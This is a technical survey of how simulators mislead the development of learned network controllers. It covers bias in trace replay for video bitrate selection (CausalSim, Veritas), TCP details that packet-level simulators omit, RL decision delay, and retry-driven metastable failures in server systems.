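$$m_t = F_{\text{trace}}(a_t, u_t), \qquad o_{t+1} = F_{\text{system}}(o_t, a_t, m_t).$$

The trace value $m_t$, such as throughput, is a function $F_{\text{trace}}$ of the action $a_t$ and the latent conditions $u_t$. The next observation $o_{t+1}$, such as the buffer level, depends on the current observation, the action and the trace value. Ordinary replay assumes that $F_{\text{trace}}$ doesn't depend on $a_t$. CausalSim makes the weaker assumption that the controller's actions don't change $u_t$.

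If CausalSim can estimate $u_t$ for each recorded step, it can calculate the throughput that a different action would have received. This is like filling in the missing entries in a table of throughputs, with a row for every possible chunk size and a column for every recorded step. Each column has only one known entry, because the player downloaded only one version of each chunk.

The simplest case is a table of rank one, where every entry is a number for its row multiplied by a number for its column. Suppose that half of all moments are slow and half are fast, and that small chunks get half the throughput of large ones:

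| | Slow moment | Fast moment |
|---|---|---|
| Small chunk | 1 Mbit/s | 4 Mbit/s |
| Large chunk | 2 Mbit/s | 8 Mbit/s |

The developer doesn't know any of this and has only the logs of two controllers. Controller A picks the small chunk at slow moments and the large one at fast moments. Its log contains small chunks at 1 Mbit/s and large chunks at 8 Mbit/s, so large chunks appear to get eight times the throughput. Controller B also picks the small chunk at slow moments, but at fast moments it picks either size with equal probability.

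Let $g$ be the unknown ratio between large-chunk and small-chunk throughput. Multiplying every small-chunk recording by $g$ converts it to what a large chunk would have received. The converted averages are

$$\text{A: } \tfrac{1}{2}(1)g + \tfrac{1}{2}(8) = 0.5g + 4, \qquad \text{B: } \tfrac{1}{2}(1)g + \tfrac{1}{4}(4)g + \tfrac{1}{4}(8) = 1.5g + 2.$$

If the developer assigned sessions to the two controllers at random, both groups experienced the same mixture of conditions, apart from chance. The averages must therefore be equal, which gives $g = 2$. The developer can then fill in the whole table from the single entry in each column.

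Without random assignment, the calculation can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose B served mostly home connections, so that three quarters of its moments were fast. Its converted average would then be $1.75g + 3$. Setting this equal to A's would give $g = 0.8$, and the developer would conclude that large chunks get lower throughput than small ones.

The controllers also have to behave differently, because two copies of A would produce the same equation twice, and any value of $g$ would satisfy it. If the developer had only averages, they would need at least as many sufficiently different controllers as there are chunk sizes.

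Real download times don't fit a rank-one table either. Even the example with a fixed 0.4-second delay needs a sum of two products, one for the delay and one for the transfer. CausalSim therefore works with more complicated tables and uses neural networks that compare the whole distribution of conditions between controllers, not just the average.

### Training CausalSim's three networks

An extractor network estimates the latent conditions from a recorded action and trace value. A prediction network predicts the result from that estimate and an action. A third network, the discriminator, is trained to identify which controller the session used from the estimated conditions alone.

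The discriminator should fail. If assignment was random and the extractor has removed the controller's influence, the conditions look the same under every controller. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's guesses and adjusting the other two networks to reduce

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} - \kappa\, L_{\text{disc}},$$

where $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction error, $L_{\text{disc}}$ is the discriminator's error, and $\kappa$ sets how much weight it gets. The minus sign rewards the extractor for making the discriminator worse.

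Each term prevents a different shortcut. The extractor could make prediction easy by copying the recorded throughput into its output, but then a controller that prefers large chunks would appear to have better conditions, and the discriminator could use that difference to identify the controller. The extractor could instead output the same number for every session. That would give the discriminator nothing to use, but the prediction network would also lack the information it needs.

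To simulate a new controller, CausalSim first estimates the conditions at every step of a recorded session. At each step, the new controller chooses a chunk, the prediction network calculates the result of that choice under the estimated conditions, and the simulator updates the buffer. The controller bases its next choice on the updated buffer.

### CausalSim's results on Puffer

Alomar and colleagues used more than ten months of Puffer's randomized data to test CausalSim on controllers they had left out of its training data. Its predicted stall rates differed from the measured ones by 2% to 28%, depending on the comparison.

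Across the paper's real and synthetic datasets, CausalSim's average error was 53% lower than that of an expert-designed simulator, which used ordinary replay with the buffer update. It was 61% lower than that of a neural network trained by supervised learning to predict the next step from recorded data. Supervised learning doesn't remove the bias, because dividing a chunk's size by its recorded throughput gives exactly the right download time for every chunk in the log. The network can therefore predict those times perfectly without learning anything else.

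Alomar and colleagues' most persuasive test involved BOLA1, a version of a hand-written controller that chooses based on the buffer level. They used CausalSim to find better settings for it. CausalSim predicted that an established competitor would stall about 1.4 times as much as the retuned variant at the same picture quality, while the ordinary simulator predicted that the variant would stall about 1.3 times as much as the competitor. When they deployed the variant on Puffer, it stalled less than the competitor, as CausalSim had predicted.

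This result shows that the bias can change a practical decision, since a developer who relied on the ordinary simulator would have discarded the better controller without trying it on viewers. It covers only one controller on one service, so it doesn't show how often replay gets a ranking backwards.

CausalSim is still too inaccurate to rank controllers that perform similarly. In the original Puffer trial, RobustMPC stalled for 0.12% of the time and Fugu for 0.13%. If a simulator overestimated RobustMPC's stall time by 10% and underestimated Fugu's by 10%, it would rank them in the wrong order. The ranking would be less affected if both errors were in the same direction, but a developer can't assume they will be when the controllers choose very different chunks.

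### Veritas and the known throughput model

Veritas, which Bothra and colleagues developed at the same time, uses knowledge of how TCP works to recover the hidden conditions without a randomized trial. The server records TCP's state at the start of each download, including the congestion window and the time since the last packet. Given that state, the chunk's size and a possible bandwidth, a hand-written formula estimates the throughput the player would get. Veritas uses this formula to infer the bandwidth from the recorded throughput.

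The formula counts the round trips needed to download a chunk. In each one, the sender transmits a full congestion window or as much as the path can hold, whichever is less, and the window grows between round trips. Suppose a round trip takes 80 milliseconds and the window starts at 0.12 Mbit and doubles each time. At 6 Mbit/s the path holds 0.48 Mbit, so the first four round trips can carry 0.12, 0.24, 0.48 and 0.48 Mbit. A 1 Mbit chunk therefore takes four round trips, or 0.32 seconds, and the player records a throughput of 3.1 Mbit/s.

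At 12 Mbit/s, the fourth round could carry 0.96 Mbit, but the same chunk would still need four rounds. The recorded throughput would be 3.1 Mbit/s in both cases, so nobody could use this chunk alone to distinguish the two bandwidths. A 6 Mbit chunk would be more informative because it would take 14 rounds at the lower bandwidth and nine at the higher one.

Veritas handles this uncertainty with a hidden Markov model, which describes a quantity that changes step by step and can be seen only through noisy measurements. In the experiments, the hidden bandwidth stayed constant for five seconds at a time, took values in multiples of 0.5 Mbit/s and could move only to a neighbouring value. The model assumed that the recorded throughput $Y_n$ of chunk $n$ followed

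$$Y_n \sim \mathcal{N}\big(f(C_n, W_n, S_n),\, \sigma^2\big),$$

where $f$ is the round-trip formula, $C_n$ is the bandwidth when the download starts, $W_n$ is TCP's state and $S_n$ is the chunk's size. The variance $\sigma^2$ allows for errors in the formula. Large chunks determine the bandwidth fairly precisely, and the limits on how fast it can change then narrow the possibilities for small chunks nearby. Veritas draws several plausible bandwidth histories, five by default, and runs the new design on each. The developer gets a range of results and can see when the log contains too little information for a firm answer.

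Bothra and colleagues tested Veritas in an emulator, where they knew the true bandwidth. They recorded sessions with MPC and a five-second buffer, on links of 3 to 8 Mbit/s with a delay of 80 milliseconds, and then asked what would have happened with a different design:

- **BBA instead of MPC.** Ordinary replay predicted lower picture quality and much more stalling than BBA really had. For the median trace it predicted an average bitrate of 3.1 Mbit/s, when the true figure was 3.5. Veritas's ranges were narrow and close to the truth.
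- **A 30-second buffer.** Veritas again came close to the real quality and stall ratio. Replay underestimated the quality on most traces.
- **Higher video qualities.** Replay predicted a median stall ratio of about 6.7%, but on most traces the true ratio was close to zero, as Veritas predicted. Veritas slightly overestimated picture quality, because the old sessions had mostly used chunks too small to reveal the bandwidth.

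These tests suit Veritas well because an emulated link has a single hidden bandwidth that follows a trace, and its delay is constant. The throughput formula leaves out packet loss, which is common on many wireless paths. When Bothra and colleagues checked the formula separately, its estimate was usually within 1 Mbit/s of the measured throughput, but those tests also used constant bandwidth and delay. CausalSim has stronger evidence, which comes from real viewers.

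Bothra and colleagues criticize CausalSim for needing a randomized trial, which may give some viewers worse video. That risk depends on the trial. CausalSim needs sessions assigned at random to different controllers, but these can all be controllers that the operator already trusts, and players don't have to pick bitrates at random. Bothra and colleagues also doubt that CausalSim can evaluate options outside the original trial, such as 8K video or a different buffer size. This objection seems strong for 8K, because CausalSim's prediction network would have to extrapolate to chunk sizes absent from its training data. It seems weaker for buffer size, which mainly affects the buffer update and the timing of requests.

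The drawback of this flexibility is that Veritas depends on its formula. Bothra and colleagues say Veritas can answer any what-if question without constraints, but acknowledge that it can't directly predict the effect of changing the TCP version. CausalSim can learn effects that nobody wrote into a formula, if they appear in the trial data. An operator with years of ordinary logs and a well-understood transport protocol might prefer Veritas, while one that already runs randomized trials has the data for CausalSim.

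### When the network reacts to the controller

Both methods assume that the hidden conditions would have been the same under the new controller. Video players can violate this assumption. Suppose a player shares a 12 Mbit/s link with one large file transfer, and the link divides its capacity equally between connections. With one connection each, the player gets 6 Mbit/s. A new player that opens three connections would get 9 Mbit/s and slow the file transfer to 3 Mbit/s. Neither method would predict this from the old logs, because both treat 6 Mbit/s as a property of the network.

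The assumption that a controller doesn't affect the hidden conditions is probably close enough for many bitrate controllers, which use one connection and let TCP determine their share of the bandwidth. It is much less plausible for congestion control, because the controller mainly affects queues and the senders that share them. CausalSim also covers load balancing, but there the hidden condition is the size of each job, which the balancer doesn't change.

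Shared links can also bias the randomized data. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) describes a live test in which both groups' traffic crossed the same links and queues. If one group's controller is more aggressive, it can take capacity from the other group, so the two face different network conditions despite random assignment. CausalSim would still train its extractor to remove that difference, and would therefore misjudge how throughput depends on the action. This seems to matter little for a small service with viewers on thousands of separate home connections, but a lot for a large service that fills the links its viewers share.

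*Data-Driven Network Path Simulation with iBox* addresses part of this problem by building a simulator of a network path from packet traces recorded at the sender and the receiver. iBox can estimate competing traffic that follows a fixed pattern, or fit a more powerful model in which that traffic reacts to the new sender. Its developers tested it with several congestion controllers on an Internet research testbed and in controlled experiments where they knew the true conditions. A reactive model still has to infer how competing traffic behaves, since the developer never observes that traffic directly.

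### Can a corrected simulator train an RL controller?

Alomar and colleagues used CausalSim to evaluate and tune controllers but left RL training to future work. Training is a harder test of the simulator because an RL policy also tries choices that no controller in the randomized trial made under similar conditions, and CausalSim's prediction network was trained on little data relevant to those choices.

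No published experiment appears to have trained an RL controller in CausalSim and then tested it on live traffic. Ordinary replay remains common in new research, including *ReForge*. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) uses Pensieve's simulator to search for network conditions where a controller performs badly. The search sets the bandwidth for each chunk, then tries every sequence of bitrates over the next few chunks to see how much better the controller could have done. With six bitrates, there are 216 sequences for three chunks and $6^{48}$ for a full 48-chunk video.

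Invented bandwidths have one advantage over recorded ones because no old controller has influenced them. But the search still compares large and small chunks at the same throughput. On a path with a substantial fixed delay for each download, this makes small chunks look better than they are, so some of the mistakes the search finds may not be mistakes on a real network.

Maguro and Unagi learned well from replayed Puffer traces despite the bias. The error in each download time would have been small if the old controllers had chosen chunks of similar size to theirs. The choice of traces may also matter more than correcting them. In *Plume*, Maguro's method of selecting traces also improved RL controllers for congestion control and load balancing, in simulation and on real platforms. Nobody seems to have measured how much a corrected simulator would add. That would require training one copy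 of a controller on raw traces and another on corrected traces, then running both on the same live service.

*Mowgli* (2024) avoids much of the problem by staying close to the logs. It learns from production logs of GCC, an existing hand-written controller, how to set the sending rate for video calls. It estimates the effect of a different choice only where the logs contain enough data for a reliable answer, and is otherwise conservative. If network conditions change substantially, the model needs new data, whereas GCC may continue to work because its built-in assumptions are broader.

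## Which protocol and timing details do simulators leave out?

Packet-level simulators calculate what happens to each packet, so they don't need recorded throughput. This makes them attractive for training congestion controllers. But their versions of TCP lack some of the mechanisms in real operating systems, and they usually treat the controller's computation as instantaneous. Both omissions change what the controller observes and how the network responds to it.

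### How TCP paces packets and detects losses

A receiver confirms the data it gets by returning acknowledgements (ACKs). The sender uses them to measure the round-trip time, estimate how fast data is getting through and detect losses. Once the congestion window is full, the sender also has to wait for an ACK before sending each new packet, so packets leave at roughly the rate at which the slowest link delivers them. On networks that hold ACKs back and release them together, the sender sends packets in bursts instead.

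Pacing uses a timer to space packets out. Suppose the slowest link carries 100 Mbit/s and the round trip takes 50 milliseconds. The path holds 5 Mbit, or about 417 full-sized packets, an amount called the bandwidth-delay product (BDP). A paced sender releases one packet every 0.12 milliseconds, and no queue forms. Without pacing, a sender with a 1 Gbit/s network card could release the whole window in 5 milliseconds, during which the slow link forwards only 42 packets. The other 375 queue, and the last of them waits 45 milliseconds. The average rate is the same in both cases, but a controller that monitors delay measures almost double the round-trip time when the sender doesn't pace.

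A plain ACK shows only how far the data has arrived without gaps. If packets 3 and 6 out of ten are lost, the plain ACKs stop at packet 2. Selective acknowledgement (SACK) also shows that packets 4, 5 and 7 to 10 have arrived, so the sender can resend only packets 3 and 6.

The sender still has to decide whether a missing packet is lost or merely late. The older method counts duplicate ACKs, which the receiver sends when packets arrive after a gap. After three of them, the sender retransmits the missing packet and halves its window. Cheng, Cardwell and colleagues (2021), in *The RACK-TLP Loss Detection Algorithm for TCP*, specify a replacement called recent acknowledgement (RACK), which uses time instead. It treats a packet as lost if both of these conditions hold:

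- A packet sent later has already arrived.
- More than the estimated round-trip time, plus an allowance called the reordering window, has passed since the sender transmitted the missing packet.

The allowance starts small or at zero. It grows when the sender learns that it retransmitted something unnecessarily, up to about one round trip.

Whether a sender counts duplicate ACKs or uses RACK matters on satellite links. Suppose a switch to another satellite shortens the route by 5 milliseconds. At one packet every 0.12 milliseconds, about 40 packets on the new route overtake the last packet on the old one. A sender that counts duplicate ACKs treats the late packets as lost and halves its window, although nothing was lost. A RACK sender that has already built up a 10-millisecond allowance waits long enough for them to arrive.

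The same standard adds a probe for losses at the end of a transfer, where no later packets arrive to trigger duplicate ACKs. If a sender transmits 100 packets and the last three are lost, the older method waits at least one second for a timeout and then shrinks the window to a single packet. With a 50-millisecond round trip, delivery takes at least 1.15 seconds. With RACK and the probe, the sender recovers in about 0.2 seconds and shrinks its window only partly. If a controller were trained with the older method, a small loss at the end of a transfer would hurt performance much more in training than on a modern server.

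### What the common simulators lacked

Valentine and colleagues listed the mechanisms that two common simulators supported before extending one of them for their August 2026 study of satellite links. INET is the library that provides TCP for OMNeT++. Cubic, a widely used congestion controller, treats packet loss as the sign of congestion. BBR instead estimates the path's bandwidth and minimum round-trip time. It uses these estimates to control how fast it sends and how much data it allows in flight, according to the draft specification of its third version at the IETF, the Internet's main standards body.

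| | INET 4.6.0 with OMNeT++ 6.4.0 | ns-3.45 | Linux, as used in the emulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SACK | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| Pacing | No | Yes | Yes |
| RACK | No | No | Yes |
| Cubic | No | Yes | Yes |
| BBR, version 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| BBR, version 3 | No | No | Yes, with a custom kernel |

*Recent acknowledgement support for ns-3 TCP* (Bakshi and Tahiliani, 2019) describes RACK as Linux's de facto method of loss detection since version 4.4, which came out in January 2016. The paper proposed a model of RACK for ns-3, but the main release still lacked one in version 45. Version 47 added a related mechanism, forward acknowledgement (ns-3 developers, 2026), and *ns-3.48 release* (Henderson, 2026) does not list RACK among the additions for June 2026.

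A simulator can also include a mechanism but implement it differently from Linux. The ns-3 documentation lists several such differences. Linux counts its window in whole packets and uses integer arithmetic, while ns-3 counts bytes and uses floating-point numbers. Linux sends two waiting packets back to back, while ns-3 paces them. More seriously, the ns-3 model of DCTCP, the data-centre version of TCP, doesn't respond to packet loss as the standard requires, so the documentation advises against using it in any simulation where DCTCP traffic loses packets. A developer who trained a new controller against simulated DCTCP traffic could easily cause such losses, since an RL controller floods the link early in training.

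The ns-3 developers compared their BBR model with Linux, and the two congestion windows followed each other closely. But the test used one sender on a steady 10 Mbit/s link, so it hardly exercised loss recovery.

### Adding the missing mechanisms one at a time

Valentine and colleagues measured what these omissions do by adding them to INET in steps. They ran BBRv3 over one simulated path and compared it with the Linux version in an emulator. The path started with a capacity of 100 Mbit/s, a 50-millisecond round trip and a queue that could hold one BDP. It then changed on a fixed schedule:

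- From 15 to 30 seconds, the capacity was 200 Mbit/s.
- From 35 to 60 seconds, the round trip took 100 milliseconds.
- From 75 to 90 seconds, the path dropped 1% of packets at random.

With SACK alone, the simulated sender could not send steadily at the estimated rate of the slowest link, as BBR is designed to do. Adding pacing brought it closer to Linux until the random losses began. The two then diverged again because the simulated sender still relied mainly on duplicate ACKs and SACK to detect losses. It entered recovery at different times than Linux, retransmitted different packets and took a different amount of time to restore its estimate of the delivery rate. Adding RACK brought its congestion window closer to Linux's.

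The traces still didn't match perfectly. Valentine and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to details such as the exact timing of ACKs, the state of the send buffer, the precision of timers and BBR's integer arithmetic in Linux, but they didn't test these separately. They added RACK only after pacing, so the experiment can't show how much RACK would have helped without pacing. They describe the match in words and don't give a numerical error.

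A harder test suggests that the remaining differences often don't matter. In each of 50 runs, the bandwidth and round-trip time changed every 15 seconds for 300 seconds, with the same changes replayed in both environments. The simulated controllers responded much like the emulated ones, even with random loss added. So an omission that mattered a lot for BBRv3 could be corrected, and the small remaining differences in arithmetic and timers didn't change the overall behavior of a single sender.

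### The time it takes to decide

A packet-level simulator's clock stops while an RL policy computes its action. *RayNet* (Giacomoni, Benny and Parisis, 2023) describes the platform that Valentine and colleagues used to connect OMNeT++ to an RL library. The platform interrupts the simulator's event loop when a decision is due, collects the observation and reward, and updates the action before the simulation continues. A policy therefore gets the same simulated result whether it takes a microsecond or a minute to compute its action.

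Giacomoni and colleagues present this as an advantage, because on a fast real network the sender may need an action sooner than the training software can calculate one. It makes training easier, but it also means that training doesn't penalize a large neural network for being slow, and that the policy never trains on observations that went stale while it was computing.

Suppose a path has a 20-millisecond round trip and the policy takes 10 milliseconds to choose a sending rate. At time zero, ACKs reveal that the link's capacity has dropped from 100 to 50 Mbit/s. The controller correctly decides to halve its rate, which had been 100 Mbit/s. Ignoring any queue that has already formed, the two environments give:

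| | Simulator with a stopped clock | Real sender |
|---|---|---|
| New rate takes effect | 0 ms | 10 ms |
| First ACK for a packet sent at the new rate | 20 ms | 30 ms |
| Data sent in the first 20 ms | 1 Mbit | 1.5 Mbit |

The link can carry only 1 Mbit in those 20 milliseconds, so the other 0.5 Mbit has to queue. That adds 10 milliseconds of delay, or half the basic round trip. If the controller makes its next decision at 20 milliseconds, the ACKs arriving on the real path still belong to packets sent at the old rate, whereas in the simulator they already reflect the lower one. A policy trained to judge each action by the next ACKs may then cut the rate again because the first cut appears to have had no effect.

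Sivakumar, Delalleau and colleagues (2019), in *MVFST-RL*, put this in terms of the standard RL model. If computing an action takes a time $\delta$, the sender keeps following the previous action $a_{t-1}$ for that long after observing state $s_t$. The next state then depends on $s_t$, $a_t$ and also $a_{t-1}$, which the standard model doesn't allow for. Their remedy is to include the last $h$ actions in what the policy observes:

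$$\hat{s}_t = (s_t, a_{t-1}, \dots, a_{t-h}).$$

Including past actions in the observation lets the policy take into account decisions whose effects haven't arrived yet. A developer who trains in a packet-level simulator also needs to simulate the delay, for instance by scheduling each action to take effect 10 milliseconds later. Otherwise the policy has no reason to learn what the past actions mean for a delayed sender.

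Making the real sender wait for each action would restore the simulator's timing, but it wastes capacity. Sivakumar and colleagues tested this on an emulated path between California and Mexico, with a decision every 100 milliseconds. Over a minute, a sender that stopped for 25 milliseconds at each decision sent 1.1% less data than one that didn't stop, and a sender that stopped for 50 milliseconds sent 11.4% less. Their own policy needed only about 3 milliseconds, so the loss depends heavily on the size of the model and where it runs. *MARLIN* (2023), another RL congestion controller, waits at least one round trip between actions so that each action's effect can show up before the next. This makes the feedback clearer, but an action can still be out of date when it takes effect.

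Simulators can make RL controllers look better than they are by leaving out the time they take to compute. *When Machine Learning Meets Congestion Control* (2020) compared three RL algorithms with NewReno, a classic hand-written controller, in ns-3 simulations that excluded this time. The RL algorithms achieved higher throughput than NewReno on simulated paths with a high BDP. When the researchers sent real data through Linux, the computation delayed the ACKs so much that the window grew slowly, and they concluded that the RL algorithms might not be usable on real networks. Their setup updated the window on every ACK, which is about the worst case for this delay. The RL controller Orca, by contrast, makes a learned decision only every 20 milliseconds.

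Language models that play games and use websites show the same effect on a longer timescale. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Realtime-Bench* that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of tasks when the environment paused while they computed. When it kept running, they completed 14% and 24%. More reasoning helped all six tested models when the environment paused, but had mixed effects when it didn't. A developer who selects controllers in a simulator that pauses could likewise choose a larger model whose better decisions arrive too late.

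### Orca's fairness

Orca combines Cubic, which adjusts the congestion window on every ACK, with a learned policy that corrects the window at regular intervals. Valentine and colleagues used the original version of Orca in the emulator and trained a new version for the simulator.

When two Orca senders competed for the same link, they divided it much more evenly in the simulator than in the emulator, whether their round-trip times were equal or different. *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, 2025) had already found that the original Orca was often unfair under emulation. On a 100 Mbit/s link with a buffer of one bandwidth-delay product, one of two identical Orca senders consistently got more than twice the throughput of the other.

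The simulator may not be the only cause, because the training algorithm had changed too. The original Orca learned with TD3, but RayNet didn't allow this, so Valentine and colleagues used soft actor-critic. They think the new algorithm and the different training environment are the likely causes. Running the new policy in the emulator would help to separate the policy's behaviour from the environment's, but they don't report such a test. Without it, their warning about decision delay is a prediction about simulator-trained controllers that the Orca results don't test.

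The two versions agreed on other measures. Both responded poorly to rapid changes in bandwidth and delay. When two Orca senders shared a 100 Mbit/s link with a large buffer, their combined throughput and delay were similar in both environments. A developer who checked only those two measures would have considered the simulated Orca a good copy. The similarity makes sense if Orca's reward leaves out fairness, as Valentine and colleagues suggest. Two policies can then earn about the same reward while dividing the capacity very differently, so small differences in training can decide which one emerges.

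Most of the hand-written controllers showed similar fairness in both environments. BBRv3 shared capacity more evenly than BBRv1 between senders with different round-trip times, as its designers intended. LeoCC, a version of BBR for satellite networks, was more sensitive to the choice of environment because it refreshes its estimates when the path changes. Small differences in how long each environment took to switch satellites affected how much delay LeoCC caused.

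### One changed setting in a radio network

The software that runs mobile network base stations has similar hidden details. Le and Nikaein (2023) tested one of them in *RAN Simulator Is NOT What You Need*, a study from the research institute EURECOM. A RAN, or radio access network, is the part of a mobile network that connects devices by radio.

The task was to support vehicles that stream video around a factory. Each vehicle needed 20 Mbit/s and a round-trip time of at most 50 milliseconds. Every 10 milliseconds, an RL policy could add one radio slot to a vehicle's allocation, remove one or leave the allocation unchanged, within a budget of 260 slots per second.

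Le and Nikaein imitated a simulator by changing one part of OpenAirInterface, a working base-station program. A base station chooses how densely to encode data, because denser encoding is faster but produces more errors. OpenAirInterface bases this choice on the error rate of the blocks it sends, while the modified version used settings based on the mobile industry's 3GPP standards. A policy trained on the modified version met the vehicles' requirements less often in tests than one trained on the original, even though the tests used the same emulated traffic and radio conditions as the training.

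Le and Nikaein's remedy, Twin5G, trains the policy on real base-station software. It trains for one device at a time and emulates interference from the others, so a whole factory's equipment doesn't have to be connected. Real software can't pause while the policy computes, so Twin5G runs the learning updates separately and keeps the delay from observation to action below 2 milliseconds. When Le and Nikaein increased this delay to 10 milliseconds, a full control interval, the policy did so badly in training that they left it out of the tests.

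Twin5G beat the alternatives by 16% on service quality and 19% on predictability. The alternatives included a standard RL policy that ignored the limits on radio slots, so these figures don't measure the effect of the changed setting alone. The comparison is still unusually well controlled, because the simulated and real software differed in only one known way. Le and Nikaein conclude that developers shouldn't use RAN simulators at all, but one setting in one task is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Twin5G still relies on models of the traffic and the radio channel, and Le and Nikaein leave errors in those models to future work.

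### What emulation still misses

Running real protocol software doesn't reveal how commercial satellite operators route traffic, assign terminals to satellites or time handovers between satellites, so Valentine and colleagues had to assume these details in both environments. If both use the same wrong handover time, their results can match and still be wrong about how LeoCC would perform on a commercial network.

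Scale is another limit of emulators. Senders in different countries use different satellites, but their paths may meet at a congested link far from both. An emulator that covers one or a few paths will miss this shared congestion. Emulators also run in real time, which makes broad testing slow. Mazilu and colleagues needed 404 hours to test 6,270 data flows.

The host computer's workload affects exactly when it handles each packet and timer, and these small variations can change a result substantially. For example, BBRv3 periodically cuts the data it has in flight to measure the path's minimum delay. Mazilu and colleagues found that if a second BBRv3 sender started just after such a measurement, on a link with a large buffer, it stopped its initial acceleration too early and never got a fair share of the bandwidth. Small variations in the start time decided whether this happened, so they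 ran every experiment five times and reported the spread. A simulator with exact timing could produce this outcome in every run or in none, so repeating the same simulation wouldn't show that the result depends on small timing differences.

Measurement is also coarser. The traffic generator that Valentine and colleagues used reports throughput every 100 milliseconds at best, and they read the kernel's statistics every 10 milliseconds. These measurements can miss bursts shorter than the interval between readings.

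Finally, an emulator's settings can make a controller look better than it is. Astraea is an RL congestion controller whose developers reported that it was exceptionally good at splitting capacity evenly between senders. Mazilu and colleagues found that the published code turned on fair queueing in the emulated links, which makes the links themselves divide capacity evenly. With an ordinary queue, Astraea's fairness was still very good but not exceptional within the range of conditions it had trained on, and it declined outside that range.

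## How do clients, servers and load balancers react to the controller?

A controller also affects behaviour outside the transport software. Client programs resend requests that take too long, viewers leave, caches fill with whatever people have been watching, and load balancers move traffic between servers. Simple simulators usually fix this behaviour before the run starts by drawing up a list of requests. That matters little while the servers have plenty of spare capacity, but near overload the simulator can miss failures that last for hours.

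### One video request

When a video player asks for its next chunk, a transport connection carries the request to a load balancer, which picks a server. The request joins that server's queue. The server looks for the chunk in its cache, a fast store of recently used files, and reads it from slower storage if it isn't there. TCP sends the chunk back to the player.

Suppose the balancer picks a busy server and the request waits two seconds. The delay can have several effects:

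- The player counts the wait as part of the download, so it records a low throughput and may choose a lower bitrate for the next chunk.
- The lower-bitrate version is a different file. If few people are watching at that bitrate, the server probably has to read it from storage, which delays other requests too.
- The connection carried no data during the wait, so TCP may start the transfer with a smaller congestion window.
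- If the player's timeout expires, it sends the request again. The balancer may give this copy to a second server while the original is still in the first server's queue.
- If playback stalls, the viewer may close the page, which removes load, or reload it, which adds some.

Simulators for bitrate controllers typically replay recorded throughput, so they leave out how the player's choices affect the servers. Simulators for load balancers typically leave out how slow servers affect the requests, because they generate those requests from a fixed distribution.

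### A ten-second fault, with and without retries

Retries are the clearest example. Suppose a group of servers can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 800. Clients wait two seconds for a reply and try each request up to three times. The servers then stop completely for ten seconds.

In a simulator with fixed arrivals, 8,000 requests pile up during the fault. After the fault ends, the servers clear the backlog at 200 requests a second, their capacity minus the arrival rate, so the queue empties in 40 seconds.

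If clients retry, they start sending second attempts after two seconds and third attempts after four, so arrivals rise from 800 a second to 1,600 and then to 2,400.

| Seconds since the fault began | Backlog with fixed arrivals | Backlog with retries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 3,200 | 4,800 |
| 10 (servers work again) | 8,000 | 19,200 |
| 20 | 6,000 | 33,200 |
| 50 | 0 | 75,200 |

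When the servers come back, a new request waits 19 seconds, but its client gives up after six. Every request therefore still produces three attempts, and the backlog grows by 1,400 a second. The servers work at full speed, but every reply arrives too late to be useful. This assumes that the queue has no limit and the servers can't tell which clients have given up.

A one-second fault would have been harmless, because only 800 requests would pile up, none would wait more than a second, and no client would retry. For that fault, the simulator with fixed arrivals gives exactly the right answer, so a developer who tested it only on short faults would find nothing wrong.

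### Metastable failures

This kind of breakdown is called a metastable failure. A temporary trigger overloads the system, and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. According to Brooker (2021), the paper in which Bronson and colleagues described these failures lists retries, caching, slow error handling and load-balancing algorithms among their sources. Engineers added many of these to make systems faster or more reliable.

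In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. They had to judge some cases from incomplete descriptions. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and outages of four to ten hours were the most common. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as faulty configurations or newly deployed code. Besides having to handle these failures, a new controller could trigger one, because it is newly deployed code too.

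They also give a load below which a system always recovers:

$$C_{\text{stable}} = \frac{C_{\text{norm}}}{w_L\, w_C}.$$

Here $C_{\text{norm}}$ is the normal capacity, and feedback can multiply the load by at most $w_L$ and divide the capacity by at most $w_C$. In the example, each request is attempted up to three times, so $w_L = 3$, and the servers keep their full speed, so $w_C = 1$. The safe load is therefore 333 requests a second. Cutting the load from 800 to 700 after the fault wouldn't help, because 2,100 attempts would still arrive every second.

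Operators rarely keep the load that low, because two thirds of the capacity would sit idle. But some do, and the simulator with fixed arrivals may be good enough for them. One database cluster in the study ran at 10% to 30% of its capacity and recovered from a severe overload without help.

A system can also recover at loads above the formula's threshold. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, simulated a server that handles 10 requests a second on average and receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds and retry up to three times. After a spike of 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, the queue was still full 600 seconds later. When they reduced the load to 8 requests a second, the server recovered quickly, although the formula guarantees recovery only below 2.5.

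The queue in this example holds about 100 requests, which together take ten seconds to process, just longer than the clients wait. Without retries, a queue of that length would drain in about 200 seconds. Alvaro and colleagues point out that the standard queueing model, with random arrivals that don't depend on the server, is either stable, so a full queue drains steadily, or unstable, so the queue keeps growing, but never metastable. A simulator built on that model therefore cannot produce a metastable failure, however long it runs.

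Small settings can decide whether the failure happens. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server with the same capacity, whose clients wait five seconds for a reply before retrying, up to five times. The normal load is 5 requests a second, and a surge raises it to 15 for ten minutes. When the queue had room for 150 requests, the server never recovered during the remaining 30 minutes, but it did recover when the queue had room for only 35. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to process, so nearly every reply is late, while a queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds, so most replies arrive in time. Giving a simulated server an unlimited queue for simplicity can therefore change whether it recovers, as well as how many requests it rejects.

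### Parts that work well alone

Testing each component separately doesn't reveal these failures. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the failures come from interactions between parts that would each stabilise on their own. A client recovers from a lost request by retrying, and a server recovers from a burst by working through its queue in order, but together they keep each other from recovering.

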